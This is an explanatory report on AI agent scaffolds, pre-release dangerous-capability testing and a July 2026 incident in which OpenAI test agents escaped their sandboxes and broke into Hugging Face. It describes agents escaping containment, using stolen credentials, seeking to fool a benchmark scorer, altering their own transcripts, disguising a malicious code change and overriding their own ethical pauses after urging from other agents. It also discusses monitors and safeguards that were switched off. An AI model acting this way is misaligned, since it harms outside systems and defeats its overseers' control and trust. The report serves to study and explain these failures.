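# Whether an unreleased AI model run as an autonomous agent poses risks that neither the model nor the agent software poses alone

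## Models, agent scaffolds and testing before release

An AI agent is an AI model running inside software that lets it act as well as write. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to work on a task. AI developers run their newest models as agents to find out how dangerous they are. They do much of this testing on pre-release models, which they use or test but have not made available to customers. Some of these models are never released. In July 2026, one such test at OpenAI ended in a real intrusion at another company. People have since disagreed over whether to blame the model, the scaffold, OpenAI's test setup or the combination. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what it would mean for a combination to carry a risk of its own.

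### What a model does and what a scaffold adds

The models in question are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, explains in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that a model alone has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. The model can write a request to use a tool, such as a command to read a file, but the request is only text until another program carries it out.

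The scaffold is that other program, which assembles the text that the model receives, picks out any tool requests in the reply, runs them and feeds the results back. It also supplies memory, either by keeping earlier steps in the text or by storing notes elsewhere and fetching them later. Hugging Face reserves "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the program that runs the loop, but acknowledges in its glossary that "harness" means everything except the model in products such as Claude Code. The broad usage suits a question about risk because network access, for example, matters just as much whichever layer provides it.

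*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, using the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a README, the file that introduces a software project to its readers. Before sending the request to the model, the scaffold puts general instructions and a list of tools in front of it, including a shell for running commands. The added text also states which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access, and when it must ask the user for approval.

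The scaffold sends all of this to the model, which returns some reasoning and a request to run a command that displays the README. The model cannot open the file itself, so the scaffold runs the command on the user's computer, adds the file's contents to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model's next output can draw on those contents and might be a request to edit the file. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message telling the user that the diagram is in place. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the scaffold starts another round by sending the entire history plus the complaint.

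In Codex, one request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, Codex condenses the history when it passes a threshold, so the model may be working from a shortened account of what it did earlier. Codex also describes to the model a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems, but Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only Codex's own shell. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Two agents with the same model and scaffold can therefore differ in what they can reach because one user connected an extra tool.

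The outcome of an agent's run is the state of the world when the run ends. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. According to the same guide, a test of "an agent" is a test of the scaffold and the model working together.

### Why developers test, and why they switch safeguards off

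Developers test a model before release to decide what safeguards it needs, meaning the refusals, filters, system prompts and reviews that limit its actions. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that these tests measure what a model can do and inform the safeguards it will have in use.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, gives developers another reason to test models as agents. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considered the code's safety chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test their strongest models. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. They must also make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation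 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), this effort has to match the skill of likely misusers and the setting in which the developer expects people to use the model. The code's examples include scaffolds and tools, so a developer who follows it will often be testing an agent even when the report is about a model.

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. OpenAI's ExploitGym, for instance, tests whether a model can discover and exploit security vulnerabilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, made an early distinction between such tests and "alignment evaluations", which test how inclined a model is to use its abilities for harm.

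A model that completes a dangerous-capability test can do the task, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given a poor test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can therefore establish a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. In their example, which is now old, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time on one class of software flaw in a security benchmark. When another team put the same model in a different scaffold, it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and 100% of the time when it had several.

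Hence elicitation, the effort to make a model show its full ability in a test through prompts, tools, training or larger budgets. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers three reasons for measuring what a model could do with some enhancement instead of taking it exactly as it comes:

- Someone may modify the model later. A thief could do so, or an employee of the developer, or anybody at all if the developer publishes the model.
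- Even if nobody can modify it, users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and testers can hardly foresee the best of them.
- An outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail these particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes that trick harder.

A model that refuses a hacking task on ethical grounds scores zero, but that score doesn't show whether it could have done the task. METR therefore classes such refusals as "spurious" failures, along with software bugs in the test. Testers often switch safeguards off for the same reason. OpenAI, for example, runs ExploitGym without the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in its products, to estimate a model's maximum ability.

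Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than any attacker at finding what the model can do, and that access to a version without safety training gives testers a head start. The testers lose this advantage if someone steals the model.

The practice seems sound to me-free readers of a score sheet only if they remember what it measures.

A score from a test with the safeguards off estimates ability but is a poor guide to how the released product will behave. Without refusals and filters, testers also rely mostly on the sandbox and human monitors to keep the agent from reaching other systems.

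### Capability, propensity, autonomy and access

Arguments about dangerous agents tend to run together four things that the README job keeps apart.

In a diagram-drawing task, capability is whether the agent could draw a correct diagram. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats a definition from philosophy, that a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

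Propensity is how likely the agent is to take an action when it is able to, such as overwriting a colleague's notes to make room for the diagram. A model can easily have a capability without being likely to use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that can explain how to develop a bioweapon but refrains. Capability and propensity are harder to separate when testing an agent. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticizes existing propensity tests for confusing propensity with capability, or with refusal mechanisms, when situations vary in difficulty. For example, an agent that leaves the notes alone may have no tendency to overwrite them, or it may have tried to and got the command wrong.

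Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person approving or directing its steps. In Codex, this depends on the approval rules, so the same model can work with close supervision in one run and almost none in another.

An agent's access is what it can reach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides access into affordances, which are the agent's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and permissions, which are its authorizations to use them. The playbook recommends limiting both to what the task strictly needs, partly because researchers disagree about which capabilities and propensities would be enough for a serious loss of control. In one of its examples, OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before taking irreversible actions, but that training failed, and nothing else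 prevented the purchase because Operator already had the access it needed to buy.

Capability and access are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that internet access makes a model more capable, including of causing harm, and so the model probably needs stricter tests. The extra capability could be attributed to either the model or the agent. When GPT-4 Turbo's result rose from 5% to 71%, the new scaffold could be described as revealing an ability the model already had or as helping to create one. METR's approach to elicitation fits the first description, and Anthropic's definition of an agent test fits the second. Some, but not all, of the dispute over "distinct" risks is about which description to use.

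### Three meanings of a distinct risk

The weakest version of the claim is that the harm requires both a model and a scaffold. This is nearly trivial, and nobody in the debate denies it. A model without tools cannot break into a computer, and a scaffold without a model has nothing to run. An intrusion carried out by an agent therefore needs both, though a model alone can still lead to harm if a person acts on dangerous text it produces.

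A stronger claim is that combining a model with a scaffold raises risk by more than their separate effects would predict. Testing this requires comparing weaker and stronger models, each in a simpler and a richer scaffold. All of these agents must be able to act to some degree, or the claim only restates the trivial one. The GPT-4 Turbo result shows that a scaffold can matter a great deal, but it covers only one model, so it can't show whether a stronger model would have gained more or less from the scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that future models might rely less on scaffolds, though they called this prediction very uncertain. If they were right, the extra effect of the combination could shrink as models improve, or even become negative.

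The remaining meaning concerns what testers can find out. The pairing may produce failures of a kind that tests of the parts would not reveal. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a formal version. Take a set of capabilities A and a list of rules, each of which yields a new capability once all its prerequisites are present. Apply every rule that fits, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure of A, or cl(A), and A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden. Now suppose the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield a forbidden capability f. Then

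cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Each part is safe and the combination is not, so no amount of checking the parts one at a time can certify the whole.

The proof is correct, but Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how harmless privileges can add up to a harmful one. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks involve joint prerequisites of this sort, but that figure covers ordinary tasks and doesn't measure how often safe parts make a dangerous whole. My main doubt about applying the theorem here is separate from that limitation.

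If u₁ is the ability to find a security flaw and u₂ is network access, the theorem reduces to the trivial claim that an intrusion needs both. A tester who knows the rule can also work out in advance what the combination will reach. The contested claim is that testers would not have predicted the failure.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young come closer to that claim. In many safety tests, researchers describe a situation to a bare model and ask what it would do. Using the answers to predict an agent's behavior assumes that the model's responses carry over to what it does inside a scaffold, an assumption Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call scaffold-generalization. They doubt it because an agent differs from a bare model in its inputs, its possible actions, its interactions with the environment and its internal processing. In their example, a model answering a questionnaire is told outright that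 its developer will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same position would have to work out that it was being replaced from an office inbox that also contained lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would present copying as an option. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that evaluating agents before deployment requires different methods than evaluating ordinary models. That advice would make sense under any of the three readings, so it does not help us choose between them.

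The dispute concerns the second and third meanings. If the second is right, testing a new model in an old scaffold will understate the danger, and the error will grow as models improve. If the third is right, even a thorough measurement of the model's abilities will miss part of the danger, and testers will have to run the model and scaffold together, with the tools and working time they would have in use. Such a test puts other people's systems at risk if the sandbox fails.

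## The July 2026 OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though no person had told them to. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it by the time OpenAI learned, a week after it ended, that its agents were responsible. Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on August 26, one by OpenAI and the other by METR with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

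### The test

ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI was running, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to break in. To prove it has succeeded, it must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data from the system under attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

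Some of the tasks have no solution, because a flaw doesn't always give an attacker a way in. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% are impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. This figure may be lower because the creators' estimate is too high, or because models sometimes got the flag by a route the task did not allow, since OpenAI checked only the flag.

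OpenAI leaves the cyber filters off for ExploitGym. The agents also ran without its products' system prompts and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior but did not run them on these tests.

Tens of thousands of agents took part. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, but the agents behind most of the intrusion ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI calls this model IM1, and METR calls it HPIM. Some agents had reasoning budgets (limits on how much text they could produce while thinking and acting) far above those in OpenAI's products. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, without direct internet access, but all of them could install software through the same internal service.

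### From the restart to the public statements

OpenAI had paused some of its tests in early July, after agents overloaded that shared service and security staff found that the agents had compromised it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent reached the public internet.

That evening an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. About 1,200 agents went on to use the same place as a message board. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the rest.

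The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems began early on July 11, when an agent got a server to disclose internal data. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every one METR had identified as a main coordinator of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but does not know. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. The attack might have gone further if the coordinators had kept running, although METR notes that the agents had found little of use by then.

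Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". The blogger Simon Willison noted in a summary of the early documents that Hugging Face did not yet know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

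On July 19 a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face. They discovered the link on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. Its investigators had also found the storage account. OpenAI, starting from its own test, and Hugging Face, starting from the break-in, had found the same traces, which leaves little doubt that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

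On July 21, OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its involvement and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The later timeline supports this only in a narrow sense, because the alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and concerned what the agents were doing inside OpenAI.

On July 28 OpenAI described the unreleased model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's full 23-page account with a seven-bullet update from OpenAI, and noted that OpenAI faced heavy pressure to disclose more. OpenAI staff presented further findings at the Black Hat security conference in early August, three weeks before the two reports came out.

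### What the agents took

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's messaging platform and its private network, among other systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories and what OpenAI calls limited internal data.

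The data included rows from private datasets and files from CyberGym, a benchmark closely related to ExploitGym. Agents copied some of this data, partly encrypted, into public datasets on Hugging Face. In at least one case, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol put rows from a private dataset into a public one.

Many people download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so tampering with those files could have spread the damage widely. As of its July 16 disclosure, the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users host on its site. Agents did modify one private code repository and propose a change to it, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live product.

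OpenAI found that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that they had entered two of these only to read data. Agents also ran code inside an application that a customer was hosting with Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure. Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI on July 19. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

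The agents could have done much more damage with the access they had. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes any agent deleting Hugging Face's data or shutting down its services. METR found one agent that had a credential for rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, citing the ethical risks, but it kept using other credentials it had no right to use.

Nearly all the detailed figures for the damage come from OpenAI. They are consistent with Hugging Face's early statement that the breach affected a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but METR did not assess the extent of the breach.

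### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and investigators used this text to work out the agents' goals. Words such as "wanted" and "believed" below refer to what the agents wrote there. The text may leave out some of what led a model to act, but it is the most direct evidence available.

OpenAI said in its July 21 statement that its models had broken in to get test solutions and had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". METR's findings complicate that account, because the agents could already produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They had worked out how to do this within hours of starting the message board, more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

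The agents doubted, however, that the flag would be enough. The ExploitGym paper describes a second condition, that the agent must have used the intended flaw to get the flag. Agents that had read the paper expected an automated scorer to examine the record of their run and fail them. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs, or other material showing how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

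OpenAI had never implemented that second check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the whole effort brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

METR's best evidence on why agents joined the attack comes from 100 that did so on the morning of July 11, during the hour with the most new arrivals. An AI model read their transcripts and labeled each reason an agent gave, so one agent could have several labels.

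| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack in its task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

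The same analysis identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records of other runs as the main motive for about 30. METR cautions that these two motives were hard to tell apart, because an agent might want old records to study the scoring. OpenAI's original explanation therefore looks more incomplete than wrong. In its August technical report, OpenAI still says that the agents sought to cheat by finding solutions online, but in the summary it published the same day, it also describes their efforts to get past the scorer.

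METR did not have time to check the labels closely, and agents that joined at other hours may have had different reasons. A few wrong labels would not change the finding that most agents in the sample were interested in the scorer, but the 60-to-30 split is much less reliable.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that logs of earlier attempts might contain something new, and that it had enough budget left to help others. Task difficulty was also a major factor. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Its agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer they worked, the more often they used methods outside the rules.

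The agents recognized that Hugging Face was outside the exercise. METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged that their actions, or those of other agents, were unintended. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

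A few agents did refuse. OpenAI quotes one that read about the break-in on the message board and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." In another case, an agent proposed to the others that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. The agent that proposed it dropped the plan, though both agents were using systems without permission.

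Such scruples rarely kept agents from joining the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% joined. It also searched all of its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

These findings make it hard to explain the intrusion by capability and access alone. The agents could break in and had found a way to reach Hugging Face, but most also chose to go ahead, often after recognizing the limits of their task in their reasoning. It is unclear from the transcripts how much of this willingness came from the model and how much from its circumstances, such as impossible tasks, long budgets and encouragement from other agents.

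### Who investigated, and what they could see

OpenAI had the fullest access to the evidence and the most at stake in how people interpreted it. It brought in outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help validate its main findings. Its report covers only technical lessons. A separate review of how staff handled earlier warning signs was still under way when the report came out.

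Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR describes the main instructions, but outsiders cannot judge their effect without reading the full wording.

METR and Redwood sent three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

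After the second visit, the METR team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. METR planned to publish with a warning about the missing data, but OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a far more complete set. To check its completeness, METR picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in the new set. METR estimates that the final data capture a little over 90% of the activity on the message board between July 7 and July 13.

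The investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- how they collaborated
- whether the benchmark itself contributed, a question that OpenAI asked METR to add

METR did not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were. On these points the public still depends largely on OpenAI's account, which METR did not see before publication and did not verify.

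OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. One marked passage concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal research model, which matters a good deal in judging whether that model was to blame. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased many others. METR admits that its concern not to discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

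Another weakness is that METR relied on AI agents for most of the analysis, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart.

They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. METR worries that its account may be too charitable about the agents' motives and may exaggerate how well they coordinated. It did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Some agents had also altered parts of their own transcripts.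 METR found only small, obvious tests of this, but could not rule out other alterations.

METR could not run new tests on the internal research model either, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The researchers could study what the agents had done in July but could not run the same model in a different scaffold to see whether its behavior changed. OpenAI has since published such a comparison, using its own evaluation.

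## Four answers to the question and the case for each

Commentators have attributed the danger to four sources: the combination of model and scaffold, the model itself, the scaffold and its lack of safeguards, and the way OpenAI set up the test. Many commented in July, when OpenAI had published little, so some of their arguments rely on details that the August reports corrected. Several hold more than one of these views.

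### The combination is a risk of its own

OpenAI makes the fullest case for this answer. Its August summary describes the company's models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to break into many computer systems if safeguards are too weak. An agent that can read other agents' messages starts from what they have already found. OpenAI argues that by pooling their work, the agents went "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". METR agrees that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached separately.

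In its technical report, OpenAI tells security teams to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. Agents can combine software flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". OpenAI is describing weaknesses in the systems under attack. Extending the point to models and scaffolds is an inference, but the events of July make it plausible. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but neither that testing nor a measurement of one agent's hacking ability would have revealed that 1,200 agents would start working together.

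The combination may also have changed what agents would do. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and carried on. A test of that agent alone might have recorded only the pause. OpenAI chose the example, though, and it doesn't show how often agents changed course for this reason.

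Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, makes a related argument in an article by Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*. Alabi thinks OpenAI relied on a single assessment at the start of the test, even though an agent can gain new capabilities during a long task and so create new risks. He argues that after each gain, testers should reassess what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue. If Alabi is right, a model and scaffold that are safe at the start of a task could become dangerous days later.

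Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, instead describes "a whole ecosystem of over 1000 agents". Cotra sees a jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. Another such jump could lead agents to try to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and Cotra thinks they will probably be capable of it within six months. But Cotra calls these changes "propensity dimensions", and a propensity can belong to the model, so the argument supports the model answer about as much as this one.

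If the danger comes from combining the model with the agent software, testing either one alone will miss it. We would then expect the internal research model to make few attacks on outside systems in short runs without other agents. We would also expect an older model to stay mostly within bounds, even with the same long budgets, impossible tasks and fellow agents.

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. The agent software accounts for only part of this, since the impossible tasks came from the benchmark and the agents set up the message board themselves. On this answer, the risk comes from combining the model with its whole working situation, and defenders still have to say which parts of that situation matter.

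### The model carries the risk

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, an organization that evaluates new AI models from a cybersecurity standpoint. He said in the AFP story *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) that the models understood that OpenAI did not want them to leave the sandbox and hack another company, "but they did it anyway". On this account, the fault lies in what the models were willing to do. A better sandbox might have stopped the attack without changing that willingness. Ladish also expects models to become harder to control as they get better at hiding their behavior.

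Ladish said this before the public had seen the agents' reasoning. The transcripts later supported the central claim, since METR found that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. There is less support for Ladish's view that the model had escaped "before it even had a plan of what to do with internet access", which would suggest that it sought access as a general advantage. According to OpenAI, the first thing agents opened on the public internet on July 8 was a bug-tracking page for an open-source project, which looks more like research for a task.

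Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, wrote in a post quoted by the news site Common Dreams, "The AI itself was the attacker." Wildeford was arguing that AI can cause harm without anybody misusing it.

The best evidence for attributing the risk to the model comes from OpenAI's account of its training. Training changes the model itself, so habits learned in training can persist in a new scaffold. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one training run that contributed to the internal research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original anyway, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behavior. Serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents also rose sharply during training. The internal research model had trained during the period when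 an earlier message board and a route to the internet were available.

An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth (2026) for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company trains its models to be good at "doing whatever it takes" to accomplish tasks. OpenAI more cautiously writes that rewarding such conduct "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. The trend during training also does not show how the model would behave under other instructions.

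Other agents have behaved similarly. The research firm Forrester describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade asked OpenAI's o1-preview to beat a strong chess program, and the model altered the game's files to win. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases make it harder to treat the July incident as a freak event. But a count of incidents can't show how common such conduct is without the number of runs in which nothing happened. Every one of these agents also had some kind of scaffold.

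If the risk comes from the model, the behavior should persist when the model runs in a different scaffold. A model with different training should also behave better in the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July test and played a smaller role in the attack, which loosely fits this prediction. A fair comparison would need the same number of runs and the same budget for each model.

### The scaffold and the missing safeguards carry it

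OpenAI also supplies most of the case for blaming what surrounded the model. Its customers' agents have protections that the test agents lacked, and OpenAI says these would have made a large difference:

- Filters on its products would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe.
- System prompts in Codex encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.
- Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.
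- The monitors that OpenAI now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Only some of these protections affect what a model tries to do. A system prompt can make a model less likely to try to attack an outside system. Auto-review can block the attack, but the model may be just as likely to attempt it. A monitor only raises an alert that someone has to act on. On June 27, OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI's result for the monitors may also partly reflect hindsight, because during its investigation the company improved its monitoring for the kinds of behavior seen in the incident.

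Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argues that people were responsible for the missing safeguards. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), he objects to describing the agent as acting on its own: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." Cools also said that the system had followed the instructions in its prompt. This is hard to reconcile with METR's later description of the prompt, which told agents to use only the specified flaw, but his point about safeguards doesn't depend on that claim.

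In *When the sandbox isn't safe*, CSET researcher Andrew Lohn defended testing with weaker guardrails because it shows people ahead of time what future models will be able to do. That is a good reason to remove refusals and filters, but not monitoring, which can be done without changing a model's score.

Zack Korman, who runs a company that makes oversight software for agents, told Booth it was "irresponsible" not to watch a cybersecurity test carefully. The anonymous OpenAI employee said OpenAI closely monitored agents on its internal Codex platform but ran evaluations on a separate system, which it did not monitor by default.

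If the risk comes from the scaffold, the same model should be far safer in a different scaffold, even on the same task. OpenAI reports that it found this in an experiment. An older model should also misbehave in the bare test scaffold if it is capable enough to try.

This explanation suits OpenAI commercially because it implies that customers are protected from the conduct seen in the test. But customers may not all have the same protection. OpenAI describes auto-review as a mode it "deploys and recommends", and people building their own scaffolds can leave out much of what Codex includes.

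### The test setup carries it

Forrester attributes the incident to reduced refusals and failed containment. OpenAI trusted the sandbox to hold while it pushed models with reduced safeguards to defeat obstacles. Forrester also faults benchmarks that reward finishing a task without penalizing an agent for crossing boundaries. It wants companies to govern such tests as offensive security operations, with independent checks of the containment, criteria for stopping and a named person responsible for incidents.

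Forrester wrote this before the August reports. It describes the models as stealing solutions to the benchmark and doesn't mention the message board or the agents' interest in the scorer. The newer evidence still supports its main complaint, because one shared service gave the agents both a way to communicate and a way out.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further. She once worked on safety at OpenAI and has audited systems in nuclear plants. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), an interview after the August reports, she argued that OpenAI had built agents to attack computer systems, equipped them to do it, put them in an insecure environment and failed to watch them. If a security researcher's worm had escaped from a badly built sandbox and spread across the internet, she said, the researcher would be in a lot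 of trouble. She also compared the incident to Chernobyl, because a badly built reactor can run out of control without anyone concluding that it is intelligent.

Khlaaf told Booth in July that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed, because agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often use an air gap, which physically cuts a system off from the internet.

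She told PBS that OpenAI gave the agents an impossible task "just to see what happens". That seems wrong, because METR describes the impossible tasks as an unintended defect of the benchmark. Her case about security and monitoring does not depend on this claim.

Other experts blame the setup too. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested in *When the sandbox isn’t safe* that OpenAI could cut the internet connection entirely, and Lohn compared test environments to labs that handle dangerous viruses. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored.

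WeLiveSecurity, a cybersecurity blog, calls the incident "a human failing to control the AI agents involved". The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* identifies human error as the attacker's biggest advantage. A single stolen credential opened several systems at once, which would have helped any intruder. According to the article, AI mattered for the scale of the attack, which involved thousands of attempts, most of them unsuccessful.

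Simple mistakes can cause such incidents even when a model doesn't find a clever way to escape. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta attacked outside companies after testers accidentally gave them internet access. In the same article, Nathaniel Jones of Darktrace argues that the surrounding infrastructure has to enforce limits because developers can't rely on a model to respect them. Jones, like Korman, works for a company that sells security products.

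People closer to the testing are less confident that containment will hold. The anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the holes that models find, but nobody can patch "every single thing that a creative AI can do". Dan Lahav, whose firm Irregular runs security tests for AI developers, called the problem "a very hard research challenge". These objections apply most strongly to sandboxes that keep some connection to other systems. Critics keep bringing up air gaps because an air gap would remove the connection that the agents exploited.

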